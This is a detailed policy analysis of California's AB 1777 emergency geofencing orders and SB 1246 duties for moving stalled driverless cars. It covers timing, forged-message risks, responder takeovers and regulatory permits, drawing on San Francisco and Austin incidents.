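Officials can phone a company to have a driverless car moved from an emergency scene, but to keep the rest of the fleet away they have to notify the company before its other cars arrive. By October 2023, San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, which runs the 911 centre, had begun sending the companies electronic notices of active firefighting scenes, with the location and how far away to stay, according to SFCTA.

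State law did not yet require companies to act on the notices, and the city had no permit it could withhold from a company that ignored them. The briefing did not report any results for the notices. Later incident figures could not easily show whether they worked, because Cruise's withdrawal late that year would have reduced the number of incidents either way.

### How an emergency geofencing message works

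AB 1777 turned the city's request into an order. Since 1 July 2026, emergency response officials in California have been able to send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing message, which directs its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, and the DMV calls the area inside it the avoidance area.

California's final law lets dispatchers, police and other peace officers, and first responders send these messages. A May 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) listed traffic control officers instead of peace officers. The change could matter in San Francisco, where parking control officers often close the streets around a fire. They may still qualify, because the list "includes, but is not limited to" the people it names. A dispatcher is usually the best person to send the message, because dispatchers know the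 address before anyone reaches the scene.

For this purpose, an emergency is a sudden and unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burning building or a gas leak qualifies, but even a large parade does not.

Officials cannot count on being able to message a company they have never dealt with, because they must first notify the company that they wish to use the system. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give them the information they need. A fire department that waits until a fire to give notice is too late. Even a department that gave notice on the day the law took effect might have had to wait until mid-August.

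The message must identify a location, by street address, intersection, coordinates or some other customary description, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. San Francisco's 2023 notices also included a stay-away distance, but the law doesn't expressly require one. If the message doesn't give a distance, the company has to guess how many blocks its cars should avoid.

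The official can use any "commonly available" means of communication, which could include an email, a text message or a form on the company's website. The law doesn't specify a data format. The company's software can draw the boundary immediately from a set of coordinates, but if the message describes the area in words, someone may have to find it on a map and draw the boundary by hand.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. An earlier version of the bill applied the order to "an autonomous vehicle in the affected area", but by May 2024 legislators had extended it to the whole fleet. This was an important improvement because many cars that obstruct a fire crew are several streets away when the fire starts. The duty also covers heavy driverless trucks.

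The order lasts for the time stated in the message, and an official can extend it. The law has no procedure for ending it early, though an official could presumably tell the company that the fire is out. The law also does not require the company to confirm that it received the message or to report when the last car has left.

An officer at the edge of the area cannot easily tell whether an approaching driverless car is following a direction to stay out. The May 2024 version of the bill would have required each car to have a signal, readable from at least 100 feet in front or behind, that could show when the car was following an emergency official's direction. The final law does not include that requirement, so the officer has to wait and see whether the car turns away.

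### Two minutes to give the order

A company meets the two-minute deadline by sending the order within that time, even if one of its cars is still in the emergency area half an hour later.

The two-minute limit applies to the duty to "issue direction" to the cars, not to the time they take to leave. The law makes this clear by putting the limit at the start of the sentence, before that duty. The California Legislature's official summary of the final bill puts "within 2 minutes" late in the sentence, so a reader could think the cars must leave by then. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, uses the same ambiguous word order as the summary and calls the messages "emergency bans".

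The California DMV's first draft of its rules, published for comment in April 2025, defined an avoidance area as a place where the operation of autonomous vehicles "is prohibited" until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. The department's *Express Terms* shows both this wording and its replacement. Commenters objected that the original definition went further than AB 1777, and the department agreed, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that it kept the narrower replacement.

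| Text | What must happen | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1777 | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | At the end of the stated duration, unless an official extends it |
| DMV's first draft | The company gives the same order, and no autonomous vehicle may operate in the area | When the agency that sent the message clears it |
| DMV's final rules | The company gives the order, as in AB 1777 | As in AB 1777 |
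| DMV's press release, April 2026 | Cars inside the area must exit, and no others may enter | At the end of the incident |

The main text of the California DMV's press release is closer to the draft the agency abandoned than to the rules being announced. A fire captain who read only that text would expect an empty street. The DMV states the duty correctly further down, in a list of highlights. It also warns of permit restrictions or suspension for cars that break the ban described in the release.

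The DMV may not have had to yield to the commenters, because state law allows it to add requirements it considers necessary for safe operation. It could probably have defended a stricter rule than the one in AB 1777. But the commenters' objection also had practical merit. Under an outright ban, a company with a car already inside the area would have broken the rule as soon as the official sent the message, even if fire engines had boxed the car in. A time limit for leaving, with an exception for cars that cannot move, would have avoided this problem and still given crews a deadline to rely on, but neither version of the rules contains one.

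The change also means that an avoidance order lapses when its time runs out, even if officials are too busy to think about it. Under the draft, the area would have stayed closed until someone remembered to reopen it. If an incident commander asks for an hour and a roof collapses after 55 minutes, driverless cars may return just as the scene becomes more dangerous, unless someone remembers to extend the order. An automatic reminder to the dispatcher ten minutes before the order expires would greatly reduce that risk.

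### How far a car travels before the order

At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes.

Suppose a dispatcher reports a fire and asks for an avoidance area one block long, and the company takes the full two minutes to act. A car 400 metres away reaches the block after 36 seconds, and a car one kilometre away after about 89 seconds. Both enter before the company instructs them, even though it has met its deadline. Traffic lights would slow them down, but a car averaging only 12 miles per hour would still travel about 640 metres in two minutes.

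If 800 driverless cars were spread evenly across San Francisco's 47 square miles, about two dozen would be within a 1.3-kilometre drive of any given block. Most would be heading elsewhere, but a single car can block a ladder truck.

A larger avoidance area helps only once the company has sent the order, because cars then turn away farther from the crew and have more time to find another route. Its size makes no difference during those two minutes before the order, when the cars have not yet received any area to avoid.

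The total time needed to clear the street has four parts:

*T* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*

Here *a* is the time from the start of the emergency until the official sends the message, *b* is the time the company takes to issue its order, *c* is the time the order takes to reach the cars, and *d* is the time the last car takes to drive out. AB 1777 limits only *b*. Software could probably reduce *b* to a few seconds if the message arrived in a form it could read. If *b* were five seconds, a car at 25 miles per hour would travel only 56 metres in that time.

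The city controls *a*. If dispatchers could have sent a message when they sent engines to the substation and Grant Avenue fires during the December 2025 blackout, a company that used its full two minutes would have issued its order about when the first crew arrived, or slightly before. An order that early would help most before anyone has put out cones. The Zoox car drove into a fire scene at that stage in June 2026.

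Dispatch software could send such messages automatically, but not for every call. The San Francisco fire department handles about 507 calls a day. If each created an avoidance area for an hour, the city would have about 21 of them at any time, many around crews treating patients indoors. Limiting automatic messages to fires, gas leaks and similar calls would keep the number manageable.

### Cars that cannot leave, or should not

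A driverless car can obey an order to leave an area only if it has a way out. On 4 July 2026, three days after the power to issue such orders took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of charge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Lurie wrote that the cars had become immobilised in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). Stalled robotaxis also blocked the tow trucks that had come to collect others (Mission Local, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

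By then, an order to leave would have done little good, because a car can't leave if its battery is flat or the street ahead is full. An order to stay away, sent while traffic was still moving, could have kept more cars from joining the queue. But officials would have had to send it before the problem was obvious, and it is debatable whether growing traffic at a planned event counts as a sudden and unexpected emergency.

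Sometimes a car should stay where it is. A car parked at the kerb inside a fire scene may be harmless there, but have no way out except across a charged hose. AB 1777 allows officials to send a message ordering cars to leave or avoid an area, but they cannot use that message to order cars to stay. A crew can ask for this through the emergency telephone line or the voice link, but must then deal with cars one at a time.

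The law's rules on these messages do not mention passengers. If a passenger's destination is inside the avoidance area, the company has to decide whether to let them out at the edge or take them elsewhere. Getting out early means a short walk for most people, but it could be a serious problem for a wheelchair user or for a nurse on the way to a hospital inside the area. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars away from major events might work as a short-term solution, but that an emergency room technician still had to be able to get to the hospital. The same concern applies to an avoidance area that covers half a city or lasts all night.

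Orders also depend on the mobile network. In its 2023 briefing, SFCTA warned that a cellular outage could cut cars off from the people who support them. A company meets the two-minute deadline by issuing the order, whether or not every car receives it. A car that does not receive the boundary may drive into the avoidance area, and it may stop there if its software responds to a lost connection by stopping. The company could have each car automatically acknowledge the order and give the dispatcher a list of those that had not replied. Crews would then know which cars to watch for, but they would still need cones and an officer at the corner to stop them.

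### Drawing the boundary

A mistake in an address can put the avoidance area in the wrong neighbourhood. San Francisco has both a 7th Street and a 7th Avenue, several kilometres apart. If a hurried dispatcher leaves out "Street" or "Avenue", the company may clear the wrong road and send more cars past the emergency. Coordinates avoid this confusion, but people are worse at noticing a wrong digit in a coordinate than a wrong street name. If a message includes both the address and the coordinates, the company's software can check one against the other.

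An area that is too small may leave out the hydrant around the corner or the street where later fire engines will wait. One that is too large sends cars onto surrounding streets that the engines may have to use. Doubling the radius of a circular area quadruples its size, so a cautious official can easily close far more of the city than necessary. A boundary on a flat map can also include an elevated freeway that passes over the scene but has no exit there.

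Setting an avoidance area is even harder during an evacuation. A wildfire's danger area may cover many square miles and move with the wind, so officials would have to keep redrawing the boundary. Keeping empty robotaxis out would free road space for people leaving, but it would also take rides away from residents who cannot drive, some of whom may already have ordered one. A car carrying a family may also have to cross part of the avoidance area to reach safety.

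In an evacuation, officials would want to give more precise instructions, such as allowing cars to drive out but not in, or letting them collect passengers along one road. AB 1777 provides only for orders to leave or avoid an area, though it does not prevent companies from agreeing to follow other instructions. Cities therefore have to work these out with each company in advance. San Francisco's proposed joint exercises would be a good place to do so.

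### Forged messages

Anyone who can send a convincing false message can remove driverless cars from part of a city. A thief might do this to keep the cars' cameras away from a burglary, and a prankster might close a downtown to them on a Saturday night. A false order could also strand passengers or push hundreds of cars onto the few streets left open, including the route to a real fire.

The two-minute limit leaves little time to telephone the sender and check, and AB 1777 does not specify how a company should verify who sent a message. The best time to solve this is the 30-business-day set-up period, when the company and the agency can exchange digital keys. The agency's system would then sign each message with a private key, and the company's software would use the matching public key to confirm who sent it and that nobody altered it. A serial number and a time stamp would let the software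 reject a genuine message that an attacker had copied and sent again the next day.

Signatures cannot protect against a stolen password or a dishonest employee with access to the agency's system, so companies also need a rule for doubtful messages. If the message closes a single block, the company should obey immediately and check afterwards, because a false closure would only lengthen a few journeys, while ignoring a real one could block an ambulance. If the message would close half of San Francisco, the company should still pass the order to its vehicles within two minutes, as the law requires, but call the 911 centre at the same time so that the agency can quickly correct a false order.

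### One message for every company

Each company can set up its own way of receiving messages, but this will become a greater burden on agencies as more companies start services. If ten agencies in a region deal separately with three companies, they need 30 arrangements, each with its own contacts, passwords and forms. A shared system that passes messages from every agency to every company would need only 13 connections.

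Separate systems also slow dispatchers down during an emergency. If a dispatcher needs one minute to fill in each company's form, the third company doesn't receive its message until three minutes after the dispatcher starts. Its two-minute limit begins only then, so it could issue its order five minutes after the dispatcher started and still be on time. Few dispatchers would have three minutes to fill in forms on a day like that of the blackout.

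A common data format would let the dispatcher draw the area once and send it to every company. Much of what it needs already exists in the Common Alerting Protocol, an open standard that American authorities use to send emergency alerts to mobile phones. An alert in this format identifies its sender and can include a polygon or circle, an expiry time and a digital signature. It can also update or cancel an earlier alert, or be marked as a test. Companies and cities would still have to agree on the instructions that only vehicles need, such as "stay where you are" or "outbound only", and on a reply reporting how many cars remained in the area.

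Other industries have similar arrangements. Some cities use the Mobility Data Specification, another open standard, to send scooter companies machine-readable rules about where people may ride. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes temporary restrictions that drone pilots must follow, instead of contacting each pilot separately. AB 1777 allows but does not require agencies and companies to adopt a common format.

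A national rule might produce a common data format. On 28 July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would create uniform safety standards and a process for local officials to ask robotaxis to avoid certain areas during emergencies. Mission Local describes these as "requests", which may be weaker than California's orders, and does not mention a data format. Tiffany Moore, Waymo's head of federal policy, said that minimum guidelines would give companies and emergency services a consistent framework, but did not say whether Waymo supported the bill. Waymo would have good reason to want a common format, since it could otherwise have to build a different system for each city.

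### Use since July 2026

The best-documented exclusion area since the law took effect was for a planned event. In October 2026, San Francisco restricted Waymo and Zoox during Fleet Week, an annual US Navy celebration with ships and an air show. The restrictions covered the entire Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero, the waterfront road, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. City transport officials said they were applying lessons from the Fourth of July. The city had not used a geofence for Fleet Week before, but SFMTA told KQED that the practice was common at other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

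Part of the boundary followed named streets, which passengers and traffic officers can understand more easily than a circle on a map. Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina or north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, according to *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026). This ban on pickups and drop-offs is weaker than the ban on operating that KQED describes, because cars could still drive through the crowd. Both articles appeared before the weekend was over, so they describe the city's plan and not its results.

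Fleet Week was also a much easier test than a fire. The companies knew where the boundary was days in advance and could stop accepting trips to the area before the crowds arrived. A festival with a published date is not sudden or unexpected, so the city presumably could not have used an emergency geofencing message for it. In his July letter, Lurie complained that California's rules did not adequately cover major incidents, "planned or not". He was right about planned events, at least under AB 1777. On 4 July, officials already had the power to order fleets away from unplanned incidents, but it had taken effect only three days earlier and the companies might not yet have been ready to receive messages.

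There is little public evidence about the emergency messages themselves. In July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco asked the fire department what crews do when a Waymo blocks them (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*). Mariano Elias, speaking for the department, said they try to drive around it. They can also scan the QR code on the car, which Elias said sometimes works. He did not mention geofencing messages, but the question was about cars already in the way, so his answer does not show whether dispatchers were using messages to keep others out.

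To judge whether the system works, a city would need to know when the dispatcher sent each message, when each company issued its order, when the last car received it, and when the last car left or stopped somewhere harmless. The dispatcher has the first of these times. The companies should have the other three, though AB 1777 does not require them to share them. A city could collect all four in a drill on a quiet street, but it would need the companies' agreement because the law allows two-minute orders only in real emergencies.

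## Moving a stopped vehicle

An avoidance order can turn other cars away from a fire, but the crew may still find a car stopped in front of the hydrant. A responder can drive it away, a remote worker can get it moving, a company technician can come and drive it, or a truck can tow it away.

| Who moves the car | Steps | Time | Who bears the risk | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A responder | Call the company, give identification, wait for manual mode, drive | Under 3 minutes in Austin, about 30 on Interstate 280 | The responder and any passenger | An unanswered call, a flat battery, crash damage, no steering wheel |
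| A remote worker | Answer the call, find the car, suggest a path the software accepts | No reliable figure; state law allows 30 seconds just to answer | People near the car, whom the worker sees only on camera | A queue of calls, a lost connection, an open door, a rejected path |
| A company technician | Travel to the scene, switch to manual mode, drive | 10 minutes on average in Waymo's 2023 figures | The technician, who has to enter the scene | Distance, traffic, a flat battery |
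| A tow truck | Bring a flatbed, free the wheels, load the car | About two hours on 4 July 2026 | The tow operator, and the company if the car suffers damage | Traffic, the wrong kind of truck, a dead 12-volt battery |

### A responder takes the wheel

Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) used a bystander's video to time the response. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned the QR code on the car to call Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he got into the driver's seat. With Waymo's staff on the line, he took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance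 crew looked for another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

The officer in Austin followed the takeover procedure in Waymo's guide, and most things went right, since the company answered, the car had power and a garage was nearby. Moving the car still took the officer away from the response to a mass shooting for about a minute and a half.

An earlier case took much longer. On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Woodside, south of San Francisco, and Highway Patrol officers escorted stranded drivers back along the freeway the wrong way. A Waymo carrying one passenger at first tried to continue southbound. An officer called the company, got permission to take the wheel, and drove the car the wrong way to a park-and-ride lot, The Almanac reported. He took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor,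 Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. The senator was promoting his own bill, and his office did not say how much of that time the officer spent waiting for Waymo.

The freeway case is also a good argument for keeping a steering wheel in the car. The software should almost always refuse to drive the wrong way on a freeway, so a remote assistant might have struggled to get it to accept that path. The officer could see that the road was closed and drove the car manually.

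A responder who takes over has to drive an unfamiliar electric car through an emergency, sometimes with a passenger who never agreed to the change of driver. Waymo's California guide does not specify who pays if the responder hits something. Manual mode also cannot move every stopped car. An I-PACE cannot shift out of Park if its ordinary 12-volt battery is dead, and it disables its motors once an airbag has gone off.

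Sometimes responders only need to keep the car from moving. Kerr reported that when a Waymo crept towards a fire hose in February 2023, police got it into Park and waited for the company to collect it. That protected the hose, but it would not have cleared the way for a fire engine stuck behind the car.

### Help from a desk

Remote movement is easiest for a crew because nobody has to get into the car, but it also depends most on the software. The car in Austin got stuck while trying to do two things at once, according to Axios, and the officer eventually had to drive it himself. Remote assistants probably do best when the car needs only a simple question answered and the street ahead is clear. When people are running across the road, a driver in the car can edge forward and watch them step aside.

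*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023) reported that unexpected stops in San Francisco had lasted from minutes to hours. When the city reviewed a sample of incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies attributed some of the problems to mistakes by their remote advisors. This is weak evidence about today's staff, but reaching a human does not guarantee a good decision.

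### Technicians and tow trucks

Waymo has its own roadside teams, who can drive a car away without taking up a firefighter's time, but both they and tow trucks have to reach the scene first.

Waymo prepared better for the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 than it had for the blackout. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict pickups, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars, Fire Chief Dean Crispen said in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The centre began receiving reports of stalled cars more than two hours before the show. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic to the cars that had run out of charge, and clearing them took two hours. A technician might have reached those cars on foot, but could not have driven them with flat batteries.

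Waymo recommends towing its vehicles on a flatbed and warns that towing the I-PACE with only the front or rear wheels lifted, or with all four on the road, can seriously damage it. The tow operator must leave the smart key in the car, keep the electrical system on, make sure the steering is unlocked and release the transmission from Park.

In its guide, Waymo makes an exception for emergencies, such as when a crew cannot reach the company. The crew may then use "appropriate means" to get the car off the road, although this will probably damage its sensors. A fire captain could reasonably take that as permission to push or drag the car aside. This may be the most useful sentence in the guide for a crew that cannot reach Waymo, but the company put it in a note at the bottom of the page on towing.

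### Cars without a steering wheel

Nobody can drive a Zoox robotaxi from the inside, so a crew has to rely on remote staff, a technician or a truck to move it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an April 2026 version of SB 1246 would have required every commercial driverless vehicle to have an emergency steering wheel that responders could use to steer, brake and move it. Zoox would have had to redesign its vehicle to comply.

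By the summer, legislators had settled for giving remote staff the ability to put a vehicle without a steering wheel in neutral so that a crew can push it. This is much cheaper than fitting a steering wheel, and it might work nearly as well on a flat street. On one of San Francisco's hills, a heavy vehicle in neutral with no brake pedal could roll away from the crew. They would need wheel chocks and someone at the company ready to apply the brakes.

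A remote command to put the vehicle in neutral also needs a working connection. A lever or switch on the vehicle would still work during a mobile network failure, one of the situations where crews are most likely to need it.

### "Not our job"

In 2023, the procedure Cruise taught for a car blocking the road needed three or four people, according to Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023). A fire engine's whole crew is about that size. Jeanine Nicholson, San Francisco's fire chief at the time, told state regulators that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". She said her crews could not watch a driverless car when they had ladders to raise. Deputy Chief Darius Luttropp said driverless car companies needed training in how to deal with firefighters, without "multi-layers of bureaucracy" in between.

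The objection is partly about money. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out for the League of California Cities that state law did not require companies to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a road. City crews had to do whatever the companies did not, at taxpayers' expense.

Companies answer that the person standing beside the car can usually move it soonest. A technician probably could not have reached the car in Austin within three minutes. When a life depends on the next two minutes, a responder should be able to take the wheel, regardless of whose job it is to move the car. The fire department's case is stronger when nobody is in immediate danger and the company could have sent its own staff.

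The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the March 2026 hearing on the blackout that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, and that her department did not consider this tenable. According to SFCTA (2026), Waymo agreed that there was too much reliance on first responders to remove its cars, and acknowledged the city's position that removing them was not the city's responsibility.

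Responders moved only a few cars during the blackout, but one was in the way of the first crew to reach the burning substation, so the low count does not mean the burden was light.

Waymo's acknowledgement committed it to very little, and its training programme weakens its incentive to send technicians quickly, because a company loses less from a delay when responders know how to take over the car. Cities still want the training, since an untrained officer would have taken longer in Austin, but they also have good reason to want a duty on the company.

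During the supervisors' questions at the hearing, another idea came up, that Waymo could use workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. A courier could shut a door that a passenger had left open, which is sometimes enough to get a car moving again. Sending a courier into a fire scene to move a car would be much harder to defend.

### What SB 1246 requires from July 2028

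SB 1246 imposes the duty that cities wanted. The Assembly passed it 65 to 11 on 30 August 2026, the Senate agreed to the final version 28 to 7 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It became chapter 1021 of that year's laws.

Some clauses of SB 1246 apply to any autonomous vehicle, and others apply only to one that "operates as a commercial vehicle", a category that includes robotaxis and freight trucks. The table follows the bill's enacted text.

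| Vehicle Code section | Vehicles covered | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 38751(b)(3) | Driverless vehicles that have an override system, except heavy trucks | Police and firefighters get access to it in an emergency |
| 38801(a) | Any autonomous vehicle | The manufacturer immediately dispatches a technician after an incident that blocks traffic, or when an emergency official asks |
| 38801(b) | Commercial vehicles | If remote staff cannot deal with an official's request, the official can call for a technician who is able to drive or tow the vehicle |
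| 38802 | Any autonomous vehicle | The DMV adopts guidelines on how soon a technician should arrive after a request |
| 38803 | Commercial vehicles without manual controls | Remote staff can put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it still |

Waymo's Jaguars have a steering wheel and pedals, so section 38803 does not apply to them. They come under the override clause, which AB 1777 had already introduced. That clause covers law enforcement and firefighters but not ambulance crews, though a paramedic can ask the company's remote operator to move the car or release it. Neither provision applies to a heavy driverless truck with an ordinary cab, because the override clause exempts it by weight and section 38803 does not cover vehicles with manual controls.

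SB 1246 gives responders access to a driverless vehicle's override system if the vehicle has one. In June the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended requiring an override system in every commercial driverless vehicle that a person could physically drive, but the enacted version does not require any vehicle to have one.

For vehicles such as Zoox's, responders get no controls and have to ask remote staff to move the vehicle. The law's list of what those staff must be able to do contains the same ambiguous "or" as AB 1777. If remote staff cannot relocate the vehicle, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, whichever the official requests. The DMV must not allow the deployment of any vehicle that fails to meet this section of the law, which probably gives companies more reason to comply than a fine would.

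Read literally, the duty to dispatch technicians applies to any incident that leaves a car obstructing traffic. If each of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the blackout had counted, the company would have had to dispatch about 145 technicians an hour, and nearly all of them would have arrived after the car had driven off. The DMV or a court will have to decide how long a car must stand still before the stop counts as an "incident".

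Requests from officials are simpler. For these provisions, the law counts traffic control and parking enforcement officers as emergency response officials, so they can ask for a technician without going through the fire department.

The law requires a company to dispatch a technician immediately but sets no deadline for arrival. The DMV's guidelines must take account of the area, the traffic, the seriousness of the incident and the size of the fleet, including whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. The guidelines are due by 1 July 2028, the day the section ordering them takes effect, so the department could wait until then to issue them. The only fixed limit is 30 minutes, ten times the length of the Austin episode. It comes from the law's penalties, which let a city sue if a commercial vehicle obstructs an emergency for longer than that after an official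 requests a technician.

Two other duties could reduce the need for technicians. Companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident that needs them, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car. This is in the law, although the official summary of SB 1246 omits it. Companies must also acknowledge an emergency geofencing message within two minutes, which AB 1777 did not require.

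### The ratio and the deadlines that disappeared

The bill started out much stricter. According to *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, the spring version required a contact to reach first responders on site within 10 minutes and at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. A later version allowed 20 minutes. By 18 May the ratio had become one to five, and the DMV was to set maximum arrival times by regulation. That version also required cars to be cleared from the road within five minutes if they could still drive, and within 30 minutes if they needed a technician or a tow.

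The Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio and the clearance deadlines, and replacing the maximum arrival times with guidelines. It called a fixed arrival time for technicians unreasonable because nobody can predict traffic, and noted that Los Angeles drivers lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion.

A rough calculation suggests that the committee's point holds in some places but not others. Suppose a technician can drive to anywhere within a mile and a half in 10 minutes of city traffic. That is an area of about seven square miles, so San Francisco's 47 square miles would need at least seven teams, which a company with more than a thousand cars in the region could afford. Waymo's whole service area around the bay is more than 330 square miles and would need at least 47 teams. A limit that varied with the density of the fleet would have been workable,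 and the DMV could still write its guidelines that way.

The ratio was harder to defend. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person supervising automated vehicles does best with about five and can briefly manage up to nine. With only three, supervisors tended to interfere with normal driving. Even judged by the evidence in its favour, the bill's original ratio was worse than the later one. The supervisors in the research also watched their vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for a car to send a request for help.

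With one remote worker for every three cars, Waymo would have needed about 700 remote workers for the roughly 2,100 cars it had in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September, if all were on the road. That is about ten times as many as it had on duty worldwide in March.

The Reason Foundation argued in April that a ratio was unrelated to how often vehicles need help per hour, trip or mile. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike although they do very different work, and that a 10-minute rule ignored geography and traffic. Vehicle design, it said, was a matter for federal regulators. Most of the provisions it criticised had been removed from the bill by August.

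The criticism of the ratio is convincing. It is less convincing when applied to the arrival time, because a limit on how long a crew waits is already close to the performance standard that the foundation prefers. The clearance deadlines in the May version were even closer.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, wanted legislators to see how AB 1777 and the DMV's new rules worked before acting. Zoox and Tesla opposed the bill individually. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which sponsored it, replied that the blackout had already shown that the existing rules were inadequate. Police and firefighters' organisations also backed the bill.

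SEIU also wanted the jobs that driverless cars create to be in the United States, which may explain some of the bill's odder provisions. One would have required any contractor supplying technicians to employ at least 50 of them. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance said this minimum seemed arbitrary and warned that it could cause delays when a small towing firm was closer. The final law keeps the minimum but also allows contractors that use tow operators already working with the police or a transport agency.

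Representative Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress would direct regulators to write a national minimum standard for how emergency workers can move a robotaxi. A single procedure for every make would help crews more than another guide. However, KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that the bill does not fund the extra training public agencies would need, an obstacle Mullin has acknowledged.

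### Should responders command the cars directly?

In 2023, San Francisco's agencies told regulators that driverless cars should obey directions from firefighters, police and traffic officers "immediately". SB 1246 requires less, because a responder's order still goes through the company's staff. A more radical system would give police and firefighters a device they could use to order a car to stop, unlock, reverse or pull over without anyone's permission.

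Such a device might save about a minute in a case like Austin, but it would matter much more in an event like the blackout. If it used short-range radio, it would also work when the mobile network was down.

If responders carried a device that could move driverless vehicles, someone else could get hold of it. Fire engines in many American cities carry transmitters that turn traffic lights green, and after ordinary drivers began to buy similar devices, Congress made their unauthorised use a crime in 2005. A false order to a robotaxi could do more harm than the delays caused by a false signal to a traffic light, because it could trap a passenger or drive the car into a crowd. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away over its mobile connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. If one stolen device could command every Waymo in a city, it could do far more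 harm than any blocked street.

Officers could also misuse a genuine device. A firefighter who wants a car out of the way and a detective who wants to stop the person inside it might send the same order. The passenger could not refuse or easily check who had sent it. Officers allowed to move cars to clear a road could gradually come to use that power to detain people without the usual safeguards, especially if they could use it from a distance. Routing orders through the company slows responders down, but it also means someone outside the police knows about each order.

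A passenger may be getting out when a firefighter orders the car to reverse, so the software should be able to reject the command. But this safeguard could also leave the car blocking the road. Removing it would clear the road more reliably, but would make the responder responsible for anything the car hit.

When a company's own staff direct the car, the company is fairly clearly liable for any harm. But if a fire officer orders the car to reverse and it injures a colleague, the company will blame the officer, and the city will blame the software for failing to detect the person behind the car. SB 1246 has no rule for this case, or even for the simpler one where a responder crashes while driving the car. Regulators have known about the problem since at least 2023, when the CPUC asked Cruise and Waymo whether liability was one reason their remote staff did not drive the cars.

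A control that works only at the vehicle could avoid most of these dangers. Firefighters already take control of lifts with a special key that works only at the lift itself. A similar control on a driverless car could let a responder standing beside it hold it still, put it in neutral or move it at walking pace. The software would continue to check for people, and the company would receive an immediate alert. Each agency would need its own digital key, which the company could cancel after a theft. Police could not use the control to summon or stop a car remotely. Legislators should settle who pays for damage before any crew uses it.

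## State permits: what the DMV and the CPUC can grant, limit and withdraw

California regulators can act within days to withdraw a manufacturer's permission to operate if it endangers people on the road. They have used that power against both Cruise and Waymo, mainly over cars that hit someone or easily could have. They have done much less about cars that only obstruct fire engines.

### What each agency examines

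The DMV judges whether a driverless vehicle is safe on the road, and the CPUC judges whether the company can look after its paying passengers. By 2026, 36 companies held a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, but only six had received one to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case in a commercial application to cover hardware and software failures, harm the system could cause even when every part works, the safety of its artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The department may ask outside experts to review the safety case. A company's first commercial application must also summarize every vehicle immobilization in the previous 12 months, meaning each time a driverless vehicle stopped in the road and needed human intervention to end the stop.

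The applicant must also name the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, but not emergency scenes or power cuts. The DMV must approve a complete application once it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" could cover a patient who gets worse because a stopped car delays the ambulance, though this isn't explicit in the rules.

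A company with a permit must apply to the DMV again before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours, adds a vehicle model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It must also drive at least another 25,000 test miles. It doesn't have to apply again to add cars, and the permit doesn't expire. Waymo could therefore put five times as many cars on San Francisco's streets under its existing permit, although the blackout showed how much depends on the number of cars each remote assistant has to help.

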